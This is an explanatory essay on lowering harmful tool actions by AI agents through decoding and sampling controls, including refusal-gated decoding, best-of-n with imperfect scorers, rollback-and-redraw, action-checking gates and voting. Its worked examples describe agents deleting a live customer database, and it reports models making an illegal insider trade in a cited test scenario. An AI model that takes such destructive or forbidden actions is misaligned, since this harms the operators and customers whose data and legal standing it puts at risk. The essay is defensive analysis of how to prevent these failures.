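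The proposed remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses two temperatures. The model first writes greedily, and a program compares its words with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the words stop matching, the program discards them and the model samples a new answer at the high temperature. If the words match an opening to its end, the user gets the greedy refusal. This method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and cut the share of prompts with at least one lapse in ten samples to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The typical request that the model didn't refuse took only 2–4% longer.

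The method can only restore a refusal that greedy decoding would have produced. It would do little for a model such as Mistral Small, which mostly went ahead with the trade at every temperature in the insider-trading scenario. The study also used single chat messages, and an agent can do harm without a harmful request. One result suggests that high temperature alone rarely causes harm. Among prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples at T = 2 were harmful.

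### Why runs still differ at zero temperature

Greedy decoding with exact arithmetic would give the same output every time, so the violation rate in a fixed context at T = 0 would be either 0% or 100%. The runs weren't identical in Libert and colleagues' sweep, where DeepSeek at T = 0 committed violations in 16 of 300 runs of the same prompt (5.3%) and Mistral's rate was somewhere between 59% and 76%.

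Greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt, mainly because of the batching effect that Thinking Machines traced, in which other users' requests on a server affect the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The order matters because, in the number format most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can make greedy decoding write "butter", and everything after it may change.

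Many engineers had instead blamed the graphics processors, which run thousands of additions at once and might finish them in a different order each time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Thinking Machines' counterargument that the usual computation has no step whose result depends on which processor core finishes first. Servers with other kinds of chips have the same batching problem.

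An operator who rents a model can't control other users' traffic, and the provider may also change its hardware or software. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) measured how much the results varied for five rented models with deterministic settings. Over ten runs of eight tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15%, and no model gave the same outputs every time. Setting a seed as well doesn't solve this. In its developer reference page *Content generation parameters*, Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is fixed.

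Libert and colleagues also repeated their batches of 300 runs six times at fixed temperatures and found that the violation rate varied by 3–10 percentage points. Lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. Chance could account for most of it, though they present it as a noise floor. The violation rate in a batch of 300 runs has a standard deviation of up to 2.9 points from chance alone, and the highest and lowest of six batches typically differ by about 2.5 standard deviations, or up to 7 points. The violation rates at T = 0 are better evidence that the runs differed, since 300 identical runs couldn't produce 16 violations.

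Operators who run a model on their own servers can remove this noise, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models, after its developers adopted and extended the Thinking Machines routines. It compares this with the 61.5% slowdown that Thinking Machines had reported. SGLang also lets operators set a seed for each request, which makes runs at higher temperatures repeatable too.

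Identical runs aren't necessarily safer. With perfectly reproducible greedy decoding, p is exactly 0 or 1 in every context, so any harmful action that remains happens on every run in that context. Mistral Small's rates in the sweep suggest that it would make the illegal trade every time on the published prompt. Reproducibility does make such failures easier to find, because a single run in each context is enough.

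Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic testing systematically underestimates risk, because rare and dangerous outputs appear only over many samples. This is a good objection to testing an agent at temperature zero and then running it at a higher temperature. The objection is weaker if the operator also runs the agent at zero, since the agent then won't draw the rare outputs in the tested contexts. The agent could still fail in untested contexts, and only testing more contexts would reveal that.

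### Which models still accept the setting

The makers of the strongest commercial models have largely withdrawn these settings. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells them to remove temperature and top-p from any request unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so an operator can't set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but the operator has to turn off reasoning to control the sampling. For an agent with dangerous tools, that could easily do more harm than good, because the sampling would be less random but the model would no longer work out which directory holds the live database before it calls a tool.

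Anthropic restricted the sampling settings in stages. In August 2025, its *Release Notes* told developers that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept temperature or top-p but not both. By April 2026, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rejected any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic notes in a migration guide that Claude Fable 5 kept the same restrictions as Claude Opus 5. In the newer *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic advises developers to leave out all three settings, as on Fable 5.1, and says some values cause an error. LiteLLM, a company whose software forwards requests to many providers, reports the same kind of error for non-default values on Fable 5.1.

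Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests with the three settings but ignore them, according to a blog post about Google's migration guide by Schmalbach, a software developer. Claude Sonnet 5 does the same for customers who reach it through OpenRouter. An error would at least stop the operator from relying on a control that isn't there. An operator can check for this by sending an open-ended prompt a few dozen times at the lowest and highest temperatures. If the answers are equally varied at both, the setting probably has no effect.

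As a replacement, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 guide recommends steering the output through instructions, and it says a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. Instructions and effort can both change p, and an instruction never to touch the database directory might help agent B more than any temperature could. But an operator has to measure their effect, because it can't be calculated from a formula the way the odds of a single token can.

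Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with any temperature or truncation setting. The three models whose violation rates changed with temperature in the sweep, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 235B and Mistral Small, are all open-weight.

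## Drawing several candidates and filtering them

An operator who can't set a model's temperature can still call the model several times and check the candidate actions before running any. The operator can rank the candidates and run the best, or check them one at a time and run the first that passes. Either method nearly eliminates failures caused by an unlucky draw if the scorer is good, but with a bad scorer, extra draws can make a rare harmful action more common than with a single draw.

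### Best-of-n with a perfect scorer

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidate actions, scores them, and runs the one with the highest score. The operator's code saves the agent's context and draws each candidate separately from it, and the scorer usually receives that context too. For the disk-space agent, the scorer could be a second model that rates each deletion request from 0 to 10, or a fixed rule that gives a low score to requests to delete a directory that a running program has open.

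Suppose the scorer always ranks safe actions above harmful ones. The agent then does harm only if all n candidates are harmful, and if the draws are independent the chance of that is

pⁿ.

With n = 16, a harm rate of 1% falls to 10⁻³², which is effectively zero, but a harm rate of 96% falls only to 52%, because only one draw in 25 is safe and 16 draws often include none. Reducing it to 1% would take 113 draws. If the harm rate is exactly 100%, drawing more candidates doesn't reduce it.

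The formula applies to one context at a time. Over many contexts, the remaining harmful action rate is the mean of pⁿ. For two draws, this is the mean of p² from the two-run test, so keeping the better of two draws leaves a rate of 0.01% for A, 0.1% for C and 1% for B.

The candidates also have to differ from each other, so greedy decoding is a poor choice. Even a moderately low temperature can make best-of-n less effective. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised the probability of a harmful token from 60% to 69%, and the best of four draws would then be harmful 23% of the time instead of 13%.

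Some systems act even when all their candidates are bad. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026) describes a filter for agents that take physical actions. The filter screens five candidate plans and picks one that passes, but if none passes, the agent carries out one of the five anyway so that its control loop doesn't stall. If each plan independently had a 96% chance of being harmful, all five would be harmful 82% of the time, and the agent would then carry out a harmful plan even with a perfect filter. An agent freeing up disk space can usually wait, so it could stop and ask instead.

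### When the scorer overrates the harmful action

Now suppose the scorer rates deletion requests by how much space they free, and the database is larger than the cache. Deleting the database gets the highest score, so a single harmful candidate is enough to win. The harm rate becomes

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which turns a 1% harm into about 15% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100. The extra draws now search for the rare harmful action.

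Most scoring errors are less extreme. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive a formula for an action at any position in the ranking. If a is the probability that a draw scores below the harmful action, best-of-n chooses that action with probability

(a + p)ⁿ − aⁿ.

A perfect scorer corresponds to a = 0 and the space-counting scorer to a = 1 − p. An intermediate case is a harmful action with p = 1% that outscores 90% of the model's draws (a = 0.9) and scores below the other 9%. Its chance of running rises to 4.1% at n = 10, then falls to 3.6% at n = 16 and 0.005% at n = 100, because the draws become almost certain to include a higher-scoring action.

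*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate is often one that the scorer overrated. Drawing more candidates creates more chances for a large scoring error to determine which one is selected.

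An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. For agent A, a scorer that rates the safe 99% of draws correctly and overrates only the harmful 1% is 99% accurate, yet best-of-16 with that scorer makes the agent act harmfully about 15 times as often. A tester should check the candidates the scorer picks at the operator's n, as well as a random sample of draws.

### Redrawing until a scorer accepts

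The operator can also draw candidates one at a time until the scorer accepts one. This usually takes fewer calls than best-of-n, because most first candidates pass in an easy context.

Suppose the scorer accepts 10% of harmful actions (its miss rate) and rejects 5% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). If the operator redraws until something passes, the chance that the accepted action is harmful is

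0.1p / (0.1p + 0.95(1 − p)).

This is about 0.1% for a p of 1% and 72% for a p of 96%. If p is 100%, only harmful actions can pass, so unlimited redrawing always ends in harm, after ten draws on average. Abstaining if none of the first five draws passes cuts the chance of harm to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and abstaining if the first draw fails cuts it to 10%.

The table gives the average harm rate of each agent under the different rules.

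| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, no scorer | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Best of 16, perfect scorer | about 0 | 1% | about 0 |
| Best of 16, harmful action scores highest | 15% | 1% | 8.1% |
| One draw, abstain if rejected | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Up to five draws, then abstain | 0.11% | 0.41% | 0.12% |
| Redraw until accepted | 0.11% | 1% | 0.12% |

Nearly all the safety in the last three rows comes from the scorer's rejections, which already cut every agent's harm by 90% on the first draw. Redrawing helps the agent finish its work. Without it, agent A would abstain in about 6% of cases, mostly because of false alarms. A few more draws reduce that almost to zero with hardly any extra harm. For agent B, the same extra draws make it more likely that a harmful request will pass the scorer.

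The operator can't tell in advance which servers are B's bad ones, but each rejection makes it more likely that B is on one. The chance is 1% before any draw, 15% after one rejection, 77% after two and 98% after three. An operator who suspects that an agent has reliable failures should stop after one or two rejections and hand the decision to a person.

These figures assume that the scorer's errors are independent from draw to draw, which may be far from true. A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time it is applied to the same request in the same context. If a 10% miss rate means that the rule always accepts the deletion on one server in ten and never on the others, five draws at p = 1 give an average harm rate of 10% instead of 41%. Unlimited redrawing would then never finish on the other nine servers. A language model used as the scorer probably falls in between, since the wording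 of the requests varies and its verdicts may vary too. An operator can check how independent the errors are by scoring several harmful requests from the same context.

### What happens when the tests are imperfect

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied redrawing on programming tasks, with unit tests as the scorer. They accepted programs that passed the tests from two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then ran those programs through much larger hidden test sets to find the incorrect ones. For most models, they drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task.

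A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited draws, a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are right. For several weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

The share of wrong programs among those accepted also grew with the number of attempts. Each draw on a task comes from the same distribution, but Stroebl and colleagues attribute the increase to the mix of tasks. The model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on the remaining tasks. Agent B's rejections work the same way, since the contexts that keep failing the check are mostly the bad ones.

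They then gave each correct program a value of +1 and each wrong program that was accepted a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. At a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The harm from deleting a customer database is far more than four times the benefit of freeing some disk space, so the limit for an agent that could do either should probably be very low, unless the scorer's miss rate is tiny. The unit tests never rejected a correct program, so the experiment leaves out the false alarms that make redrawing worthwhile for agent A.

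### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Researchers often describe the strength of best-of-n by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of the chosen outputs and the model's original one. With natural logarithms, this is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, which is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n draws. An agent choosing between two directories is a long way from that. In their example with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n.

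Because the bound grows slowly, best-of-n usually keeps much of the model's original behaviour. But this doesn't protect against rare harms, since a large relative change in a rare action's probability adds little to the divergence. Raising a harm rate from 1% to 15% takes a divergence of only 0.27, and the bound for n = 16 would by itself allow a rate of about 55%.

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Best-of-n can run a harmful action only if at least one of the n draws contains it, so with any scorer the harm rate can't exceed n × p, which is 16% here. When p is 1, best-of-n produces zero divergence and leaves the harm rate unchanged.

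### Experiments with imperfect scorers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the early measurements that later work builds on. Asking people to judge hundreds of thousands of answers would have been too expensive, so a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) with 6 billion parameters took their place as the source of the true scores. Smaller reward models, trained on its preferences, acted as the imperfect scorers. As n increased, the true score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. It followed the curve

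d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the training data limits the gain. They treated a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the true ones and trained scorers of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The improvement grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the divergence, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n the divergence is roughly log n, so the useful number of draws should rise roughly in proportion to M.

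Their theory also assumes that a scorer learns nothing from the comparisons about an answer that appears in none of them. Real scorers do generalise between similar answers, but one trained on ordinary disk-cleaning requests may have had no training example of an answer that deletes a live database, and best-of-n is good at finding answers that the training data didn't cover.

Khalaf and colleagues looked for ways to stop before the true score falls. In a controlled test, they drew 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the scorer correct except in the top 5% of its scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. They compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. From about 50 draws onward, a well-tuned soft best-of-n had a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n. Their program HedgeTune finds the best setting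 from a sample of answers that have both the scorer's score and a true score, but the sample has to contain the harm. If p is 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 draws would not contain it about 90% of the time.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as the number of draws n increases, the true score either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true score, which seems too broad. Suppose an agent has two harmful actions, one drawn 10% of the time that outscores half of all draws and one drawn 1% of the time that outscores everything else. By Beirami and colleagues' formula, the chance of selecting either harmful action is 11% with one draw, 13% with two, 8.8% with seven and 15% with sixteen, so it reverses twice. An operator who tested only up to n = 7 would wrongly expect more draws to keep reducing the harm.

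Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good alternative. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, it is

C/n + √(n × ε²).

C measures how rarely the model produces good outputs, and is 25 when 4% of draws are safe. ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary draws. More draws shrink the C/n term by making a good candidate more likely to appear, but they enlarge the other term by exposing more of the scorer's errors. The researchers also construct cases where the shortfall does grow with n.

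One test used the small model Phi-3-Mini with 8,192 candidates per question. Compared with a single draw, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6% with the smallest of four scorers and raised it by 13.1% with the largest.

Their alternative method, InferenceTimePessimism, calculates a threshold from the scores and accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on how far its score is above the threshold. It raised accuracy by 0.9% with the smallest scorer and 12.4% with the largest. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers picked its best setting but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws.

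A setting called β controls how cautious the new method is. In one invented case, a harmful action has a p of 1%, and the scorer wrongly gives it 1.0 and the safe action 0.9. With β at 0.25, the new method's harm rate levels off at about 1.4% however many draws it makes, whereas best-of-n reaches 15% at 16 draws and keeps rising with more. In a second invented case, the harmful action has a p of 96%, and the scorer correctly gives it 0 and the safe action 1. At the same β, the new method's harm rate is 81%, compared with 52% for best-of-16. The caution that keeps a scoring error from making a rare harm much more likely also makes the method less likely to choose a rare safe action.

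All these experiments judged text answers and not tool calls, so they don't give harm rates for agents.

### CARE, a system that rolls back and redraws

CARE (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) redraws parts of an answer while the model is still writing it. The system holds back the most recent tokens, 40 in the main tests, before the user sees them, and a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard model finds the text unsafe, the system deletes the held-back tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and writes that part again, up to five times.

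The simplest way to rewrite the part is to sample again from the same model in the same way. Hu and colleagues' method first has the model criticise what it wrote, starting with the words "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism becomes part of the answer and affects everything the model writes after it.

On BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety, 12.28% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were harmful in a pilot run without any intervention. Plain redrawing lowered this to 10.06% and self-criticism to 4.53%. Self-criticism also slightly reduced quality. Its answers beat those of a GPT-4o reference model 56.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for plain redrawing.

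Plain redrawing therefore removed less than a fifth of the harm, even with several attempts, most likely because the user's request and the earlier part of the answer stay in the context and can keep p high for the next 40 tokens. Self-criticism is closer to a new instruction than to a pure sampling control, because it adds new text to the context and so the model draws from a different distribution.

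Hu and colleagues' tests of more retries and longer buffers fit this explanation. With self-criticism, allowing up to 28 retries with a short buffer left the harm rate at about 4.5%. A longer buffer with a single retry lowered it to about 1%, perhaps because the model went back to a point before much of the harmful text. But longer buffers made users wait longer, and both changes reduced answer quality.

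A single automated classifier measured the harm. If it was also the guard, any harmful text it missed would have passed the check and been counted as safe in the results. CARE's rollback also works only while the text is hidden from the user, so an agent would need to hold each tool request until the check finishes.

### Checking agents' actions before they run

Several systems from 2026 put an accept-or-reject check between an agent's request and the tool. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) includes the instructions for one such check on a customer-service agent. Under these instructions, the verifier must approve searches for a customer's account and reject any database change requested before the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. A narrow rule like this makes it harder for a persuasive but harmful request to get a high score, but the verifier still has to judge correctly whether the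 agent has confirmed the identity.

*POLAR* (2026) checks whether an action can be undone. In its strictest mode, it refuses a tool call that changes something unless it finds a series of later calls that would reverse the change and that scores at least 0.80. On a server with a tool for rebuilding the cache but no backup of the database, this could let an agent delete the cache but not the database. The check would work equally well for agents A and B, because it doesn't depend on how often the model proposes the deletion. In another mode, *POLAR* looks for a word of consent in the user's recent messages and asks for confirmation if it finds none. This search could let a deletion through because the user said "yes" to an earlier question.

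Blocking actions can make an agent less useful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reports a test of an action-blocking gate on ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that use tools. At its main setting, the gate had a harmful-action rate of 0.0% and allowed 44.3% of cases to proceed. A gate that blocked everything would also have a rate of 0.0%, so the 44.3% is needed to judge whether the gate is useful. The test had three repeats of 640 episodes each. If each episode supplied one action, zero harmful actions in 640 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

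## Resampling the same model and voting

Filtering needs a scorer that can distinguish good actions from bad ones. Resample-and-vote doesn't, because it runs the action the model requests most often. Voting makes harm less likely if the model chooses the safe action more often than the harmful one, and more likely if it doesn't. An operator can avoid that added risk by running no action when the samples disagree, but then the agent gets less work done.

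### The majority formula

Suppose each draw is either the harmful action, with probability p, or one particular safe action, and the draws are independent. The number of harmful draws then follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly j harmful draws out of n is

C(n, j) × pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. If n is odd there are no ties, and the harmful action wins when it has more than half of the draws. With five draws it needs three, four or five, so the harm rate is

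10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A vote of five reduces a p of 1% to about 0.001%, and a p of 10% to about 0.9%. Average harm therefore falls from 1% to about 0.001% for agent A and to about 0.09% for agent C. It stays at 1% for agent B, because on its bad servers all five draws are the same deletion.

Whether more draws help depends on which side of one half p lies. Suppose the code has counted n votes and then draws two more. The new votes change the winner only if the lead was a single vote and both of them go against it. This can turn a safe result into a harmful one or a harmful result into a safe one, and the difference between the two chances is the change in the harm rate:

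C(n, m) × pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ × (2p − 1), where m = (n + 1)/2.

Only the last factor can be negative. Each extra pair of draws therefore lowers the harm rate when p is below one half and raises it when p is above one half. The change is slow when p is close to one half. If p is 45%, five draws lower the harm rate only to 41%, and getting it down to 1% would take more than 500 draws.

With three or more possible actions, an action can win the vote with less than half of the draws. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that as the number of draws grows, the vote settles on the answer that is most probable in a single draw. In the earlier example, one opening line (40%) led the agent to delete the database and two others (30% each) led it to delete the cache. Greedy decoding deleted the database every time. A vote of five lowers the chance of harm from 40% for a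 single draw to 32%, because both of the other openings produce votes for deleting the cache. If one of them instead led to compressing old logs, deleting the database would be the most common action. A vote of five would then do harm 45% of the time, with ties broken at random, and a very large vote would do harm almost every time.

### Voting and lower temperature can disagree

Libert and colleagues' insider-trading sweep provides some real values of p, since each violation rate comes from repeated runs of one prompt. They didn't test voting, so the voted rates below are calculated on the assumption that runs are independent. Qwen3 235B made the illegal trade in about 30% of runs at temperatures of 0.7 and above, and a majority vote of five runs would cut this to about 16%. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 53% of runs at a temperature of 0.6, and a vote would raise this slightly, to 56%. Mistral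 Small's rate was between 59% and 76%, and a vote would raise a rate of 70% to 84%.

Lowering DeepSeek's temperature from 0.6 to 0 cut its violations from 53% to 5%, but voting at 0.6 would have made them slightly more common. The two controls can have different effects because voting compares whole actions, while lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over one token at a time. An operator who learns that one control helps a model therefore can't conclude that the other will.

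If the runs were independent, a vote of five on DeepSeek at temperature zero would reduce the rate from 5.3% to about 0.14%. But runs at temperature zero differ only because of batching and similar effects on the server. Five copies of a request sent at the same moment might land in the same batch and produce the same output, so the operator should test the vote itself before relying on this figure.

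### The unanimity rule

Under the unanimity rule, the code carries out an action only if every draw proposes it, and otherwise abstains. The harm rate is then pⁿ, the same as for best-of-n with a perfect scorer, but the operator pays for it in abstentions. With one safe action and one harmful one, the chance of abstaining is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| | One draw | Majority of five | Unanimity of five | Abstentions under unanimity |
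|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 0.001% | about 0 | 4.9% |
| Agent B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Agent C | 1% | 0.09% | 0.0001% | 4.1% |
| One context, p = 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% | 83% |
| One context, p = 53% | 53% | 56% | 4.2% | 94% |
| One context, p = 70% | 70% | 84% | 17% | 83% |

Unlike a majority vote, a unanimity rule can never make a harmful action more likely, because pⁿ is never larger than p. It also needs fewer draws. Requiring two draws to agree would bring agent C's rate down to 0.1%, about as low as a majority of five, and the agent would abstain in 1.8% of cases. The code can stop as soon as two draws differ, so cases with disagreement often need fewer draws than the rest.

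Neither rule helps with agent B, because its five draws agree on the bad servers just as they do on the good ones. An operator who treats agreement as a sign of safety will be most confident about the requests that delete the database every time.

### A million steps with a vote at each one

Voting has worked extremely well on one long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt gave the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model wrote the next move and the resulting position.

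Their voting rule doesn't fix the number of draws. The code keeps drawing until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer. If a single wrong answer has probability p and the right answer has the rest, the wrong one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

This raises the odds of the wrong answer to the power k, which is what a temperature of 1/k would do if it acted on whole answers instead of tokens. The turning point is again at one half. Over s moves, the chance of making no mistake at all is

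[1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

If p is 0.1%, a million moves without a vote would almost certainly include a mistake. The formula gives a success rate of about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly. The k needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would need only a slightly larger k.

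The code also discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format. Both seemed to be signs that the model had become confused early on, and repairing such an answer would let that confusion affect the vote. Error rates were around 1 in 1,000 for short answers and around 1 in 10 for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

To check that the errors were independent, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. This is the two-run test, and the result looks like agent A's. The test has limited power, though, because if about 10 steps failed in the first run, finding no repeats would still be compatible with a quarter of such failures repeating on average.

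In the full run, some errors clustered on the same steps. When the code accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on noticeably more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors. One step still needed 18 votes before the right answer was three votes ahead. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in the published samples of the wrong answers, the model took the first disk on the list to be the top one. Two groups of wrong answers contained the same illegal move but different resulting positions. Because the code required exact matches, it counted them as separate candidates, which made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

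Agents rarely work under such favourable conditions. The method needs steps so small that the right answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely, and it needs all the right answers to look alike. In the puzzle, the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions, and each position had exactly one right move. A disk-space agent has to work out for itself which files matter, and it may have several acceptable requests available. It also reads far more than one puzzle position, including any misleading notes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between draws to break up clusters of errors. That could help if odd wording caused the problem, but rewording the engineer's request would leave the out-of-date note in place on agent B's bad servers.

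### Votes that help on average and hurt on hard cases

Most sets of tasks contain contexts on both sides of the turning point. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, including a set called AVERITEC on whether evidence supports a factual claim. As they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000, accuracy on this set rose and then fell. More calls improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones. On one hard question, a single call gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost always choose that wrong answer.

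The same can happen with harmful actions. Suppose an agent's p is 10% in nine contexts out of ten and 60% in the tenth, for an average of 15%. A vote of five lowers the average to 7.6% and a vote of seven to 7.3%. With larger votes the average rises again, towards 10%, because the harm rate in the first nine contexts is already close to zero while the rate in the tenth keeps rising. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of calls also gives seven here. But although a vote of seven gives the lowest average, it raises the harm rate in the tenth context from 60% to 71%.

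*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about safety and the law. The questions cover subjects such as domestic violence, privacy and housing, and draw mainly on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. Each of 20 models answered every question five times, and its most common answer became its final answer. Average accuracy rose for 18 of the models, by 0.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. It fell by 0.6 points for Vicuna-13B, the least accurate model.

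The largest gain was for Vicuna-7B, which gave the most variable answers and averaged only 43% on a single draw. Voting can help below the turning point of one half when there are more than two options, because the right answer then only has to be the most common one. Cao and colleagues conclude that majority voting can make models safer, but their data show only that it makes models slightly better at recognising the lawful option in a test. The data don't show whether an agent with access to tools would then choose that option, and the overall averages don't show how many questions got worse.

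### Filtering on disagreement works better than voting

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) directly compared the two rules using agents with tools to search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Mehta ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, for a total of 8,000 runs. Mehta then simulated votes by picking runs at random from each set of ten.

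A majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points. Using all ten runs raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 4.4 points and slightly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's. The unanimity rule gave an answer only if three runs agreed. Under this rule, Llama, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 answered 54% to 62% of the questions, and their accuracy on those questions was 6 to 14 points higher than a single run's. Gemini answered 65% and gained only 1.2 points.

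For harm, an operator cares about how many bad actions the agent takes in total, which accuracy on the answered questions doesn't quite measure. The table therefore converts Mehta's figures into shares of all 200 questions.

| Model | Wrong answers, one run | Wrong answers, unanimity of three | Right answers, one run | Right answers, unanimity of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 6.9% | 73.6% | 46.9% |
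| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 7.5% | 81.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 17.2% | 72.2% | 47.5% |

Requiring unanimity removed about three-quarters of Llama's wrong answers and about 60% of Claude's, but also roughly a third of each model's right answers. For Gemini, skipping a third of the questions at random would have removed nearly as many wrong answers. Requiring five runs to agree reduced wrong answers only a little further, to 6.4% for Claude and 4.7% for GPT-5.

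Voting is limited by questions that the agents got wrong in much the same way every time. Mehta calls a question consistently wrong if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and the most common answer was wrong. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions were consistently wrong, depending on the model. They made up a quarter of Llama's errors and 61% of Claude's, which fits with Llama gaining the most from a vote. One annotator judged that, on the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistently wrong answers were actually right but had been marked wrong, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

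Mehta notes that voting improved accuracy by 5 to 17 points in earlier work on models that answer in a single turn. Mehta attributes the smaller gains here to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a bad path. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why independent runs would all take the same wrong path. They would do so only if the model prefers the early mistake, meaning p is already high at that step.

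Mehta took votes on the final answers of complete runs, and an operator can't repeat complete runs on a live server. The operator can still sample the next request several times and take a vote, but agreement on the second step was little better than chance at predicting whether the final answer was right. Agreement on a request to delete something may be more informative, since that request is itself the harmful action, but the study didn't measure this.

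At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini followed identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs until Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. An operator who didn't check whether the runs differed would have counted copies of the same run as separate votes, and the unanimity rule would have approved nearly everything.

### Evidence on harmful actions

All of these studies measure whether answers are correct. Published tests of how voting affects agents' harmful actions are hard to find, and *SafeLawBench* is perhaps the closest.

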